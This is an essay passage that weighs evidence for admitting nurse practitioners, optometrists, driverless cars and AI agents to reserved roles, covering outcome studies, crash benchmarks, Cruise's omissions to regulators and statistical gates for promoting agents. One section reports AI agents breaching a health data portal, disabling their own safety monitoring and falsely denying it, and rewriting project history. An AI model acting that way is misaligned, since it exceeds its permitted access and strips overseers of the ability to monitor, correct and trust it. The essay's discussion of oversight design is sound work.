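Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, used the timing of state laws to estimate how independence affected the population. The Journalist's Resource lists eight states in the study and reports that the probability of an adult having had a checkup in the past year rose by 3.3 percentage points in the two years after independence. The number of adults who rated their care as excellent rose by 8.6%. Emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can usually control fell by 11.6%.

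Alexander and Schnell (2017), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied what happened when 18 states, between 1990 and 2014, let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's involvement. Residents of those states then reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health a month, about 5% of the average. That is only two days a year per person, but two-thirds of people reported no bad days, so the improvement was probably larger for the rest. The gains were at least twice the average in areas short of psychiatrists. Deaths related to mental health also seemed to fall, but the estimate for the whole population was imprecise.

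Opioid prescriptions rose after the same law changes, but Alexander and Schnell's measure of deaths, which includes overdoses, did not. A study that counted only opioid prescriptions might have concluded that the laws were harmful.

More recent work is less favourable. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) examines which patients responded to law changes between 2010 and 2019. Ahn's summary of the results, *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026), reports that people with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, an increase of 46%, and slightly fewer to primary care physicians. Healthier people did not significantly change whom they saw. New diagnoses became more common. Among people with fewer existing conditions, the probability of being newly diagnosed with high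 blood pressure rose by 3.4 percentage points. But physical health scores fell, though by less than clinicians would consider meaningful, and emergency visits rose modestly among the sickest patients.

Diagnoses could rise without an improvement in health for several reasons. Treatment for high blood pressure takes years to prevent a stroke, and people may feel less healthy once they know they have a disease. Ahn also considers overdiagnosis and poor treatment, but the survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The finding about who switched matters for every other study of this kind, because if nurse practitioners see sicker patients on average after a law change, their average results will get worse even if they work exactly as before.

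### Emergency departments for veterans

In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022, revised December 2025) analysed 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the following three years.

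Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, but on days with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. They did not compare places before and after the change. Managers set the staff rota months ahead and patients arrive unpredictably, so patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were working were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to their health.

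| | Nurse practitioners' patients | Physicians' patients | Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner, from the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.25 points higher |

In the raw figures, nurse practitioners look faster, cheaper and safer than physicians, but the rota comparison reverses all three results. Departments had been giving nurse practitioners healthier patients, and statistical adjustment did not fully correct for this. Their cases appeared to cost 30% less before adjustment and 10% less after adjustment for age, vital signs, diagnosis, 31 other illnesses and other patient characteristics, but they actually cost more. An institution that compares its agent's cases with its clinicians' cases should expect the same problem, especially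 if the agent hands difficult cases to the clinicians.

The effect on deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11. About 1.2% of all patients died, so the result is compatible with a rise in deaths of roughly a tenth.

Seeing a nurse practitioner raised costs by 7% for fairly simple cases, 12% for the most complex quarter, and 25% for patients with the most severe conditions. Preventable hospital stays were more common among nurse practitioners' patients in the simpler cases, not significantly different in the most complex quarter, and 3 percentage points less common among the most severe. Chan and Chen think the additional care that nurse practitioners gave severe patients may have protected them. Nurse practitioners also admitted far more of these patients to hospital at the first visit.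 The study therefore supports giving nurse practitioners simpler cases to save money, but not the common assumption that quality is safest in those cases.

Differences between individual practitioners were larger than the average difference between nurse practitioners and physicians. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner is more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, replacing a practitioner at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th adds about $900,000 a year in medical spending, roughly three times the average gap between the two professions.

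### Nurse anaesthetists and a law that changed little

In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, let state governors opt out of its rule that a surgeon or anaesthesiologist must supervise nurse anaesthetists. Fourteen states had done so by 2005. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) examined 481,440 hospital stays from 1999 to 2005. It found no evidence that deaths or complications increased after states opted out, and recommended ending the requirement everywhere.

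Their own figures suggest that the title goes too far. They report how often a nurse anaesthetist provided anaesthesia with no anaesthesiologist involved.

| | 1999 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that opted out | 17.6% | 22.5% | +4.9 points |
| Other states | 7.0% | 12.0% | +5.0 points |

The difference between the changes is −0.1 points, so opting out seems to have had no effect on who gave the anaesthetic, as Dulisse and Cromwell acknowledge. If a law hardly changes practice, a finding that it caused no harm is little evidence that the practice it allows is safe.

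Before a state opted out, a nurse anaesthetist working without an anaesthesiologist still needed supervision from the surgeon. Billing records don't show how much supervision surgeons gave, so these figures may miss a change in it. According to Dulisse and Cromwell, surgeons largely deferred to the anaesthetist anyway. The study may therefore be better evidence that ending nominal supervision did no harm than that ending active supervision would be safe.

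The yearly death rates are also too erratic to support firm conclusions. Among patients of nurse anaesthetists working alone in the opt-out states, 1.76% died in hospital in 1999, 3.01% in 2001 and 2.03% in 2005. Mortality in 2005 was therefore higher than in 1999 but lower than in 2001.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Summary of Research Studies Comparing Anesthesia Professionals* (2015) objects that fully independent nurse anaesthetists generally treat low-risk patients having low-risk procedures, so studies of them should not guide policy on all anaesthesia. Dulisse and Cromwell's data partly support this. In the opt-out states, cases handled by anaesthesiologists working alone averaged 8.3 on a standard complexity scale, compared with 7.2 for nurse anaesthetists working alone, and each extra point was associated with a 7% higher risk of death. The researchers adjusted for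 complexity, but the results from the veterans' emergency departments make it hard to be confident that the adjustment was enough.

The society also points out that the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists funded four of the five studies favourable to nurse anaesthetists. The association funded this study, as the article discloses. The society's remaining objection, that "no difference" is easy to find, is a fair criticism of any study without a non-inferiority margin.

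### Laser eye surgery by optometrists

Optometrists examine eyes and treat many eye diseases, but they are not medical doctors. Eye surgery has traditionally been reserved for ophthalmologists, who are medical doctors. In 1998 Oklahoma let optometrists perform laser trabeculoplasty, which lowers eye pressure in patients with glaucoma. Stein, Zhao and colleagues (2016) compared the two professions' results. In *House Bill 349 Will Allow Optometrists to Perform Laser Eye Surgery*, Szmyd attached their article to testimony against a similar bill in New Hampshire.

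The study covered 1,384 eyes that 57 ophthalmologists and 23 optometrists treated between 2008 and 2013. Optometrists' patients had another laser treatment on the same eye in 35.9% of cases, and ophthalmologists' patients in 15.1%. After adjustment, the rate of repeat treatment was 2.89 times as high for optometrists' patients (95% confidence interval 2.00 to 4.17). This difference may not mean that optometrists do the procedure badly, because the timing of the repeats suggests other explanations.

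| Share of eyes treated again | Ophthalmologists | Optometrists |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 3.9% | 24.9% |
| Within 3 years | 17.7% | 34.3% |
| Between 6 months and 3 years, among eyes not yet treated again (calculated) | 14% | 13% |

All of the excess arose in the first six months. Much of it came soon after day 10, when Medicare's payment for the first procedure stops covering follow-up care. Between days 11 and 30, optometrists treated 10.3% of eyes again, compared with 1.1% for ophthalmologists. Stein and colleagues suggest that some optometrists may have split the treatment into two sessions, out of caution or to be paid twice, or may not have waited long enough for the first session to work. The insurance claims contain no eye pressure readings, so they can't be used to tell whether either group's patients ended up with worse glaucoma. Of the eyes treated by optometrists, 2.1%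 later needed conventional glaucoma surgery, compared with 4.3% of those treated by ophthalmologists, though the first figure represents just five eyes.

The American Academy of Ophthalmology helped fund the research. The article's recommendation that other states be cautious until someone explains the difference is still reasonable. But the study has no before-and-after comparison, and it is at least as informative about how optometrists schedule treatment as about their skill.

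A 2025 study by Bae and Sigaud used difference-in-differences to examine YAG capsulotomy, a short laser procedure that clears cloudiness after cataract surgery. After states allowed optometrists to perform it, the number of Medicare patients they treated rose by about 46 per 100,000 enrollees, nearly twice the sample average. The combined total for optometrists and ophthalmologists did not change significantly. When Sigaud presented the study to Maine legislators in *Testimony on LD 1803*, he nevertheless said that the reforms were associated with more people receiving the procedure, which this part of the analysis does not establish. The analysis excludes Oklahoma and Kentucky, where optometrists have had this authority longest, because their laws predate the data.

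Review of Optometry's *Ophthalmologists' Analysis Challenges Narrative of Improved Drive Times for OD-Performed Laser Procedures* reports on another study, which covered five states and found no association between wider scope and shorter drives to a practice. Better access is a leading argument for these laws, but so far the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for nurse practitioners' prescribing.

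### Why the studies disagree

Separating access from quality per visit resolves some of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people in an area need treatment but physicians can see only 600, of whom 90% do well. Nurse practitioners then gain independence and treat 350 people: 200 who would otherwise have seen a physician and 150 who would have gone untreated. If 85% of the nurse practitioners' patients do well, and people without treatment don't recover, the number who do well rises from 540 to about 658, even though the success rate per patient treated falls from 90% to about 88%.

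In a second area, physicians already see all 1,000 people. If 350 of those people go to nurse practitioners instead, the number who do well falls from 900 to about 883. The law helps the first area and slightly harms the second, even though the nurse practitioners are equally good in both.

Alexander and Schnell's results fit the first area, since the gains were largest where psychiatrists were scarce. Chan and Chen's fit the second, because everyone in their sample saw either a nurse practitioner or a physician. The two results are compatible. The effect of admitting an AI agent would likewise depend on both local services and the software.

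The setting also matters. Chan and Chen cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang suggesting that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may perform no worse than physicians in veterans' primary care clinics. Those clinics see simpler cases than emergency departments, but the non-physicians also worked under supervision for most of the study period, so it is unclear how much of the better result comes from the setting.

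Researchers also tend to count whatever the available records contain. Insurance claims record a second laser session but not eye pressure, and hospital records capture deaths, which are rare, more reliably than slow recoveries. Agents' logs will similarly show how many prescription renewals an agent issued and how quickly, but probably not which patients stopped taking the medicine.

### Permission by task, case mix and setting

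The findings of these studies apply to a particular task, mix of cases and setting, not to a whole profession. That is also the most sensible unit for granting permission. The New Hampshire bill would have authorised optometrists to perform three laser procedures. Stein and colleagues studied one and Bae and Sigaud another, but neither study measured complications. Permission defined by a profession and a type of instrument covers much more than anyone has tested.

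The veterans' data suggest how much the mix of cases can affect costs. Chan and Chen estimate that having nurse practitioners instead of physicians treat a quarter of all emergency patients would cost the system a net $129 million a year, even though nurse practitioners earn about half as much. With the same staff and departments, giving them the least complex quarter of patients would cost only about one-fifth as much as giving them a quarter of average complexity.

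Physicians vary so much that similar limits might be reasonable for them too. Their licences generally don't restrict them to simple cases, on the theory that long training prepares them for the unexpected. That argument doesn't apply to agents. An agent's permission should also specify the version it covers.

Limiting permission to certain kinds of case requires someone to sort the cases. In the emergency departments, nurse practitioners treated 24% of ordinary cases but also 11% of the most severe ones. Chan and Chen suggest that triage staff sometimes misjudged severity, or that the physicians were busy. If an agent sorts its own cases, the limits work only as well as the agent can recognise a hard case. Limits that other software can check, such as a list of drugs, a maximum age or a recent blood test, are safer, though they will exclude some patients the agent could have helped.

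Setting is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the description of a task. The veterans' emergency departments had to keep at least one physician on duty at all times, so even the independent nurse practitioners had a physician nearby. Their results would be weak evidence of how nurse practitioners would do in a rural clinic with no physician in the building.

### Staggering the rollout of an agent

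An institution introducing an agent at many sites can get a better comparison than most of these researchers had by starting the sites in stages, in random order. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. For example, a health system with 12 clinics could draw lots, start the agent at three clinics in January, and add three more each quarter. The clinics still waiting provide the comparison, as the states that kept their old laws did. Because the order is random, the early clinics are not systematically the most eager or best staffed.

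The clinics need to count outcomes for everyone who asks for the service, including people the agent passes to a clinician. Comparing only the agent's own cases would repeat the problem that made nurse practitioners look cheaper than physicians. The clinics also need to record the share of cases the agent decides. If that share is tiny, a finding of no harm would be as uninformative as the one for nurse anaesthetists.

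*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a computerised warning system through its staggered rollout at 19 hospitals in northern California. Patients who triggered an alert where the system was running were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals where it was not yet running. The hospitals did not start in random order, and the system only warned nurses, who decided what to do. The study is more a precedent for evaluating a system through a staggered rollout than for giving an AI agent authority.

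A single site could copy the rota design by switching the agent on for randomly chosen days. Suppose 5.3% of all patients have a problem on days with the agent and 5.0% on days without it, and the agent handles 60% of cases on its days. The estimated effect on the patients it handles is 0.3 / 0.6, or an extra 0.5 percentage points. This assumes the agent has no effect on the other 40%. If it frees clinicians to spend longer with them, the comparison between days is still valid, but the estimate for the agent's own patients is not. The design also requires that staff not save difficult cases for days without the agent. It suits one-off decisions such as triage better than long-term prescribing, where the same patient may come back on both kinds of day.

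Utah already has some of what it would need for a staggered comparison, because each of Doctronic's groups of medicines moves to the next phase separately. If the state collected data on hospital admissions and missed refills for everyone taking those medicines, evaluators could compare changes among patients whose group had advanced with changes among those whose group had not. Under the current rules, common medicines will tend to advance first because they reach the required number of renewals sooner. Choosing the order at random among groups that have qualified would make the comparison more convincing, but it would cause some delay for the groups chosen last.

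## Operating records and incident reports

Once an AI agent is at work, its operating record can grow much larger than any trial. The record covers ordinary conditions and the version of the software now in use. But whoever runs the agent usually also keeps the record, and has reasons to leave out the worst cases. Driverless cars are the best example of both the value and the faults of such records, because for years they have been doing a job once reserved for humans.

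### California's permits for driverless cars

California admits driverless cars in three steps, each requiring its own permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver who can take over, then with nobody at the wheel, before it may run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules, which the state adopted in April 2026. A car must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases, and a heavy lorry 500,000. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

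Meeting the mileage condition proves little by itself. In the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.4 per 100,000. A car that was only as good as the average driver would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing both phases without such a crash. Like Doctronic's 250 renewals, the condition requires a set amount of work but no particular result. It probably helps mainly by giving engineers time to find faults.

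The new rules do more to improve the records collected afterwards. Manufacturers must report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Hard braking is much more common than crashes, so it may reveal a problem sooner. Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which creates a record that the manufacturer does not write.

The DMV can also respond in proportion to what it learns, by limiting a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather. It can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk". *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the rules do not define this term. It adds that certain changes require a permit modification, so the state has some control over what a manufacturer may alter after approval.

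### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In its published comparison with human drivers, Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
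|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates and treat the human benchmark as exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is still not a plausible explanation for any of these differences, and the benchmark is a more serious source of doubt.

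Waymo builds its benchmark from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, using a method that Chen and colleagues described in 2024. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

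The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from several companies for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car driving over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or possibly for only 159.

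Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The result depends on how the researchers read short and often partly redacted descriptions, but they counted every doubtful case against Waymo. They asked what a reasonable person would have reported partly to account for crashes that human drivers never report, without having to estimate how many there are.

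Both comparisons find that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Unreported crashes account for some of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area and Waymo's cars spent more time on busy city streets. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 90% lower than the benchmark by its own method and 76% lower by theirs. A regulator who only wants to know whether the cars beat the average driver can accept either comparison, but one who requires a particular reduction would have to specify the benchmark as carefully as trial designers specify a margin.

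Critics have also asked how many of Waymo's cars are empty, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt and so lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars they sampled were empty, and that 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but they cannot explain most of it.

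The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions were 96% less common than the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. The driver behind would usually be at fault, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute, so a regulator looking for a weakness might start with these crashes.

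Waymo's comparison with human drivers has several limits. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It also combines all its software versions, saying that separating them would leave too few miles for each. Recent versions account for most of the miles, so the average is not badly out of date, but a fault introduced last month would hardly affect it.

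Records from driverless car companies other than Waymo support far weaker conclusions. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo has published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

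Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it then moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and did not receive the full footage until 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver.

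The order says first that the cars were not safe for public use, because the attempt to pull over suggested that they might not respond properly when a person was hurt. It also says that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the department to judge the cars in time. Either ground might have justified action. But the shorter account left out the attempt to pull over, which was where the fault lay, so the department did not see it. That account described only a car braking for someone whom another driver had knocked into its path, which would have counted in Cruise's favour.

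Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm could not determine which video the DMV saw. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to mislead them.

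That last finding deserves some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report also omits General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to a federal charge of submitting a false report. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a written account, due within one day, that left out the dragging. Cruise gave federal officials the full video that same day but did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and to have its safety compliance supervised for three years.

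California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) left Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver in force, so the suspension was a demotion rather than a complete ban. This was easy to do because each step had its own permit. An institution that gives an AI agent a single all-purpose approval would have no lower step to return it to.

Cruise's report also mentions "over five million miles of total driving" before the crash. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that a person might have reported to the police. That is about eight per million miles, twice the human rate in their study. The real rate could be higher if safety drivers were present for some of those miles, or lower if the total was well over five million. If Cruise had been required to report its driverless mileage in a standard form, the DMV might have had a reason to look more closely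 before one of the cars dragged someone.

### One pilot at the controls

Aviation regulators have taken the opposite approach to a similar request. Airliners need two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rested. More advanced automation would do some of the second pilot's work.

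The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the risks and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as two pilots with current cockpits. They did not have adequate answers for several ordinary situations:

- the pilot at the controls becomes ill or falls asleep;
- the pilot makes a mistake that a colleague would have noticed;
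- the pilot needs the toilet;
- the resting pilot wakes to an emergency and is still too groggy to take over.

The study found that evidence was missing that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. It did not show that flying with one pilot is dangerous, but EASA treated the missing evidence as reason enough to hold back. Airlines in Europe continue to fly with two pilots, and the agency has set aside its early plans for new rules and turned to research on "smart" cockpits, which could first be proven with two pilots still at the controls.

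California, by contrast, let companies collect evidence on public roads. One reason for the difference is that a car in difficulty can usually stop, while an aircraft cannot. Airline accidents are also so rare that an operating record would take a very long time to reveal a modest increase in risk. And a safety driver can substitute fairly well for the human who will be absent in the final arrangement, whereas a second pilot who sits alert beside the first, ready to help, removes the hazards that the study could not resolve. For a reserved role that resembles airline flying in these ways, most of the evidence has to come before admission.

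### Agents in general use

Most AI agents have gone into use without a permit. Their developers learn of misbehaviour from monitoring, users or the people affected, and then decide what to publish. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

One of the most serious incidents took place in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", and that the government did not hear of it until September. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal did not know they had a breach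 to investigate. By contrast, US rules gave Cruise one day to file its first report, and Utah's newer prescribing pilots allow 24 hours.

Four days after the count reached 19, OpenAI described two more cases. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can switch off its monitor can also remove incidents from its own record. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when it rewrote a project's history during the UK test in July.

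OpenAI's disclosures are useful because each can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and other developers can check their own agents for it. But readers can infer almost nothing about how safe the agents are from the number 19.

### Why a count is not a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing the amount of work in which incidents could have occurred. The rate for OpenAI's agents would be 19 per million if the 19 incidents had occurred in a million tasks, and a thousand times lower if they had occurred in a billion. A rising count might mean that the agents were behaving worse, or only that more people were using them.

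*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes incident reports on driverless cars, which alert a regulator to events, from studies that relate those events to exposure, such as miles driven. Only the studies can support a comparison with human drivers, and even they depend on matching the roads and conditions. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of incidents, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have. If a type makes up a smaller share of an agent's incidents than of people's, the agent is relatively good at avoiding that type. This can guide engineers, but an agent with a reassuring mix could still have incidents at twice the human rate.

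Incident counts are also usually too low. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an incident and reports it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident-reporting systems with a review of patients' records. The systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because staff had not considered the others reportable. Developers of agents are unlikely to do better than trained hospital staff with established reporting systems.

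Undercounting matters more when developers miss different shares of their incidents. Suppose two developers' agents each cause 100 incidents. One developer notices 80 and publishes 72 of them, while the other notices 20 and publishes 10. An institution that favored the lower published count would choose the developer that knows less about its own agents, and would discourage the other from looking for incidents.

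A second source of reports can help estimate how many incidents went unreported. If a developer records 40 incidents, an outside auditor finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the developer has caught 12 of the auditor's 30, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all incidents, the total is about 40 / 0.4, or 100, of which 42 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous events, which is likely here, so it is best read as a minimum.

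### How hospitals watch the people they admit

A licensed doctor also needs privileges from a hospital to perform specified procedures there. In 2007 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced a focused review for anyone with a newly granted privilege. This review resembles a gate for admitting AI agents to reserved roles. A colleague might watch a surgeon's first few operations, read the notes afterwards, or ask the nurses and anaesthetists who were there. The hospital decides in advance what it will check and for how long.

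The focused review applies even to a surgeon with 20 years' experience elsewhere, because the hospital has not yet seen that person work with its own staff and equipment. An agent that has done well at one clinic would also need a fresh check at the next. After the focused review, the hospital reviews each practitioner's results at least once a year and can return someone to focused review if the results raise a concern. A surgeon who performs an operation only six times a year produces too few results for this ongoing review to distinguish skill from luck. An agent may do the same task six times in a minute, so its ongoing review could be much more informative than a doctor's.

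Records of problems also need to follow a practitioner from one hospital to another. Since 1990 the US National Practitioner Data Bank has collected reports of malpractice payments, disciplinary action by licensing boards, and hospital decisions that restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. Hospitals must consult it before they grant privileges and every two years afterwards, so a doctor who loses privileges in one state can no longer start again in another without the new hospital finding out.

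A hospital can learn from the National Practitioner Data Bank that another hospital restricted a doctor's privileges only if the other hospital reported it. In *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), the advocacy group Public Citizen found that nearly half of US hospitals had never reported a restriction. The government had expected about 5,000 such reports a year but received an average of about 650. A hospital can avoid reporting by keeping a suspension to 30 days or less. Malpractice payments are harder to hide, because the insurer that pays has to report them and has less reason to protect the doctor. But a doctor can still stay out of the data bank if the settlement names only the hospital.

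### What a usable agent record needs

The first requirement is exposure, meaning how much work the agent did. For prescribing, this would be the number of renewals the agent decided, by drug, with separate totals for those a clinician approved beforehand. Teoh and colleagues ask for the equivalent in driving, with miles by month and location and a clear record of whether a human, a remote operator or the software was in control just before a crash. The unit also matters, because a developer could make an agent's incident rate look very low by counting every step it took or including thousands of trivial tasks, much as empty miles lower the injury rate of a taxi fleet.

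Incident reports have to use a fixed severity scale that is also used for people. The federal reports on driverless cars use injury categories that do not match those police use, and descriptions such as "minor damage" are vague. An agent's record could use a hospital's scale for harm to patients. It should also include near misses, such as a dangerous prescription renewal that a pharmacist stopped, because these are more common than injuries and often have the same cause.

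Each entry also needs the agent's version, including its underlying model, instructions and tools. Combining data from different versions can hide a bad update, as in this invented record.

| | Renewals | Serious errors | Errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900,000 | 9 | 10 |
| New version | 100,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 13 | 13 |

The combined error rate has barely moved, but the new version's rate is four times the old version's. If the two were equally safe, the new version would have four or more errors only about 2% of the time. That would be a good reason to return to prior review while someone reads the four cases, though it doesn't prove there is a fault.

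Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to add to the record. In San Francisco, another agency gave the DMV information that Cruise had not. For prescribing, the best outside reporters would be pharmacists and emergency departments, because they see the patients an agent has harmed and lose nothing by reporting it. They would need to know that an agent had issued the prescription, as pharmacists in Utah already do. The logs should also be stored where the agent cannot alter them.

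Aviation has a good way to hear from people who would otherwise stay silent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The reports are meant to reveal hazards early. Because they are voluntary, they can't show how often incidents happen, and NASA warns against using them to calculate a rate. An institution that uses agents needs a similar channel for staff who notice something odd, along with compulsory reports of serious harm and a full count of the agents' work.

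## How many cases justify a step up

Once an institution has counted an agent's cases and failures, it can calculate which failure rates they rule out. It first has to decide what counts as a failure, what failure rate it could tolerate, and how often it is willing to promote an agent that exceeds that rate.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails each case independently with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* cases with no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

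| Cases with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 250 clean cases might never fail, or it might fail once in every 100 cases and have been lucky. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so an agent that fails once would need about 47,000 cases to meet the 1 in 10,000 standard. A second failure raises the bound to 6.3/*n*.

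The 3 also depends on the confidence required. It rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 at 50%. Carmakers sometimes use the 50% level for components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND.

### What Legion's gates let through

The two gates in Legion Health's Utah pilot allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 decisions and at most nine in the next 1,000. For an agent with a true disagreement rate of *p*, the chance of passing the first gate is the sum of C(250, *d*) *p*^*d* (1 − *p*)^(250 − *d*) for *d* from 0 to 4.

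| True disagreement rate | Passes the first gate | Passes the second gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
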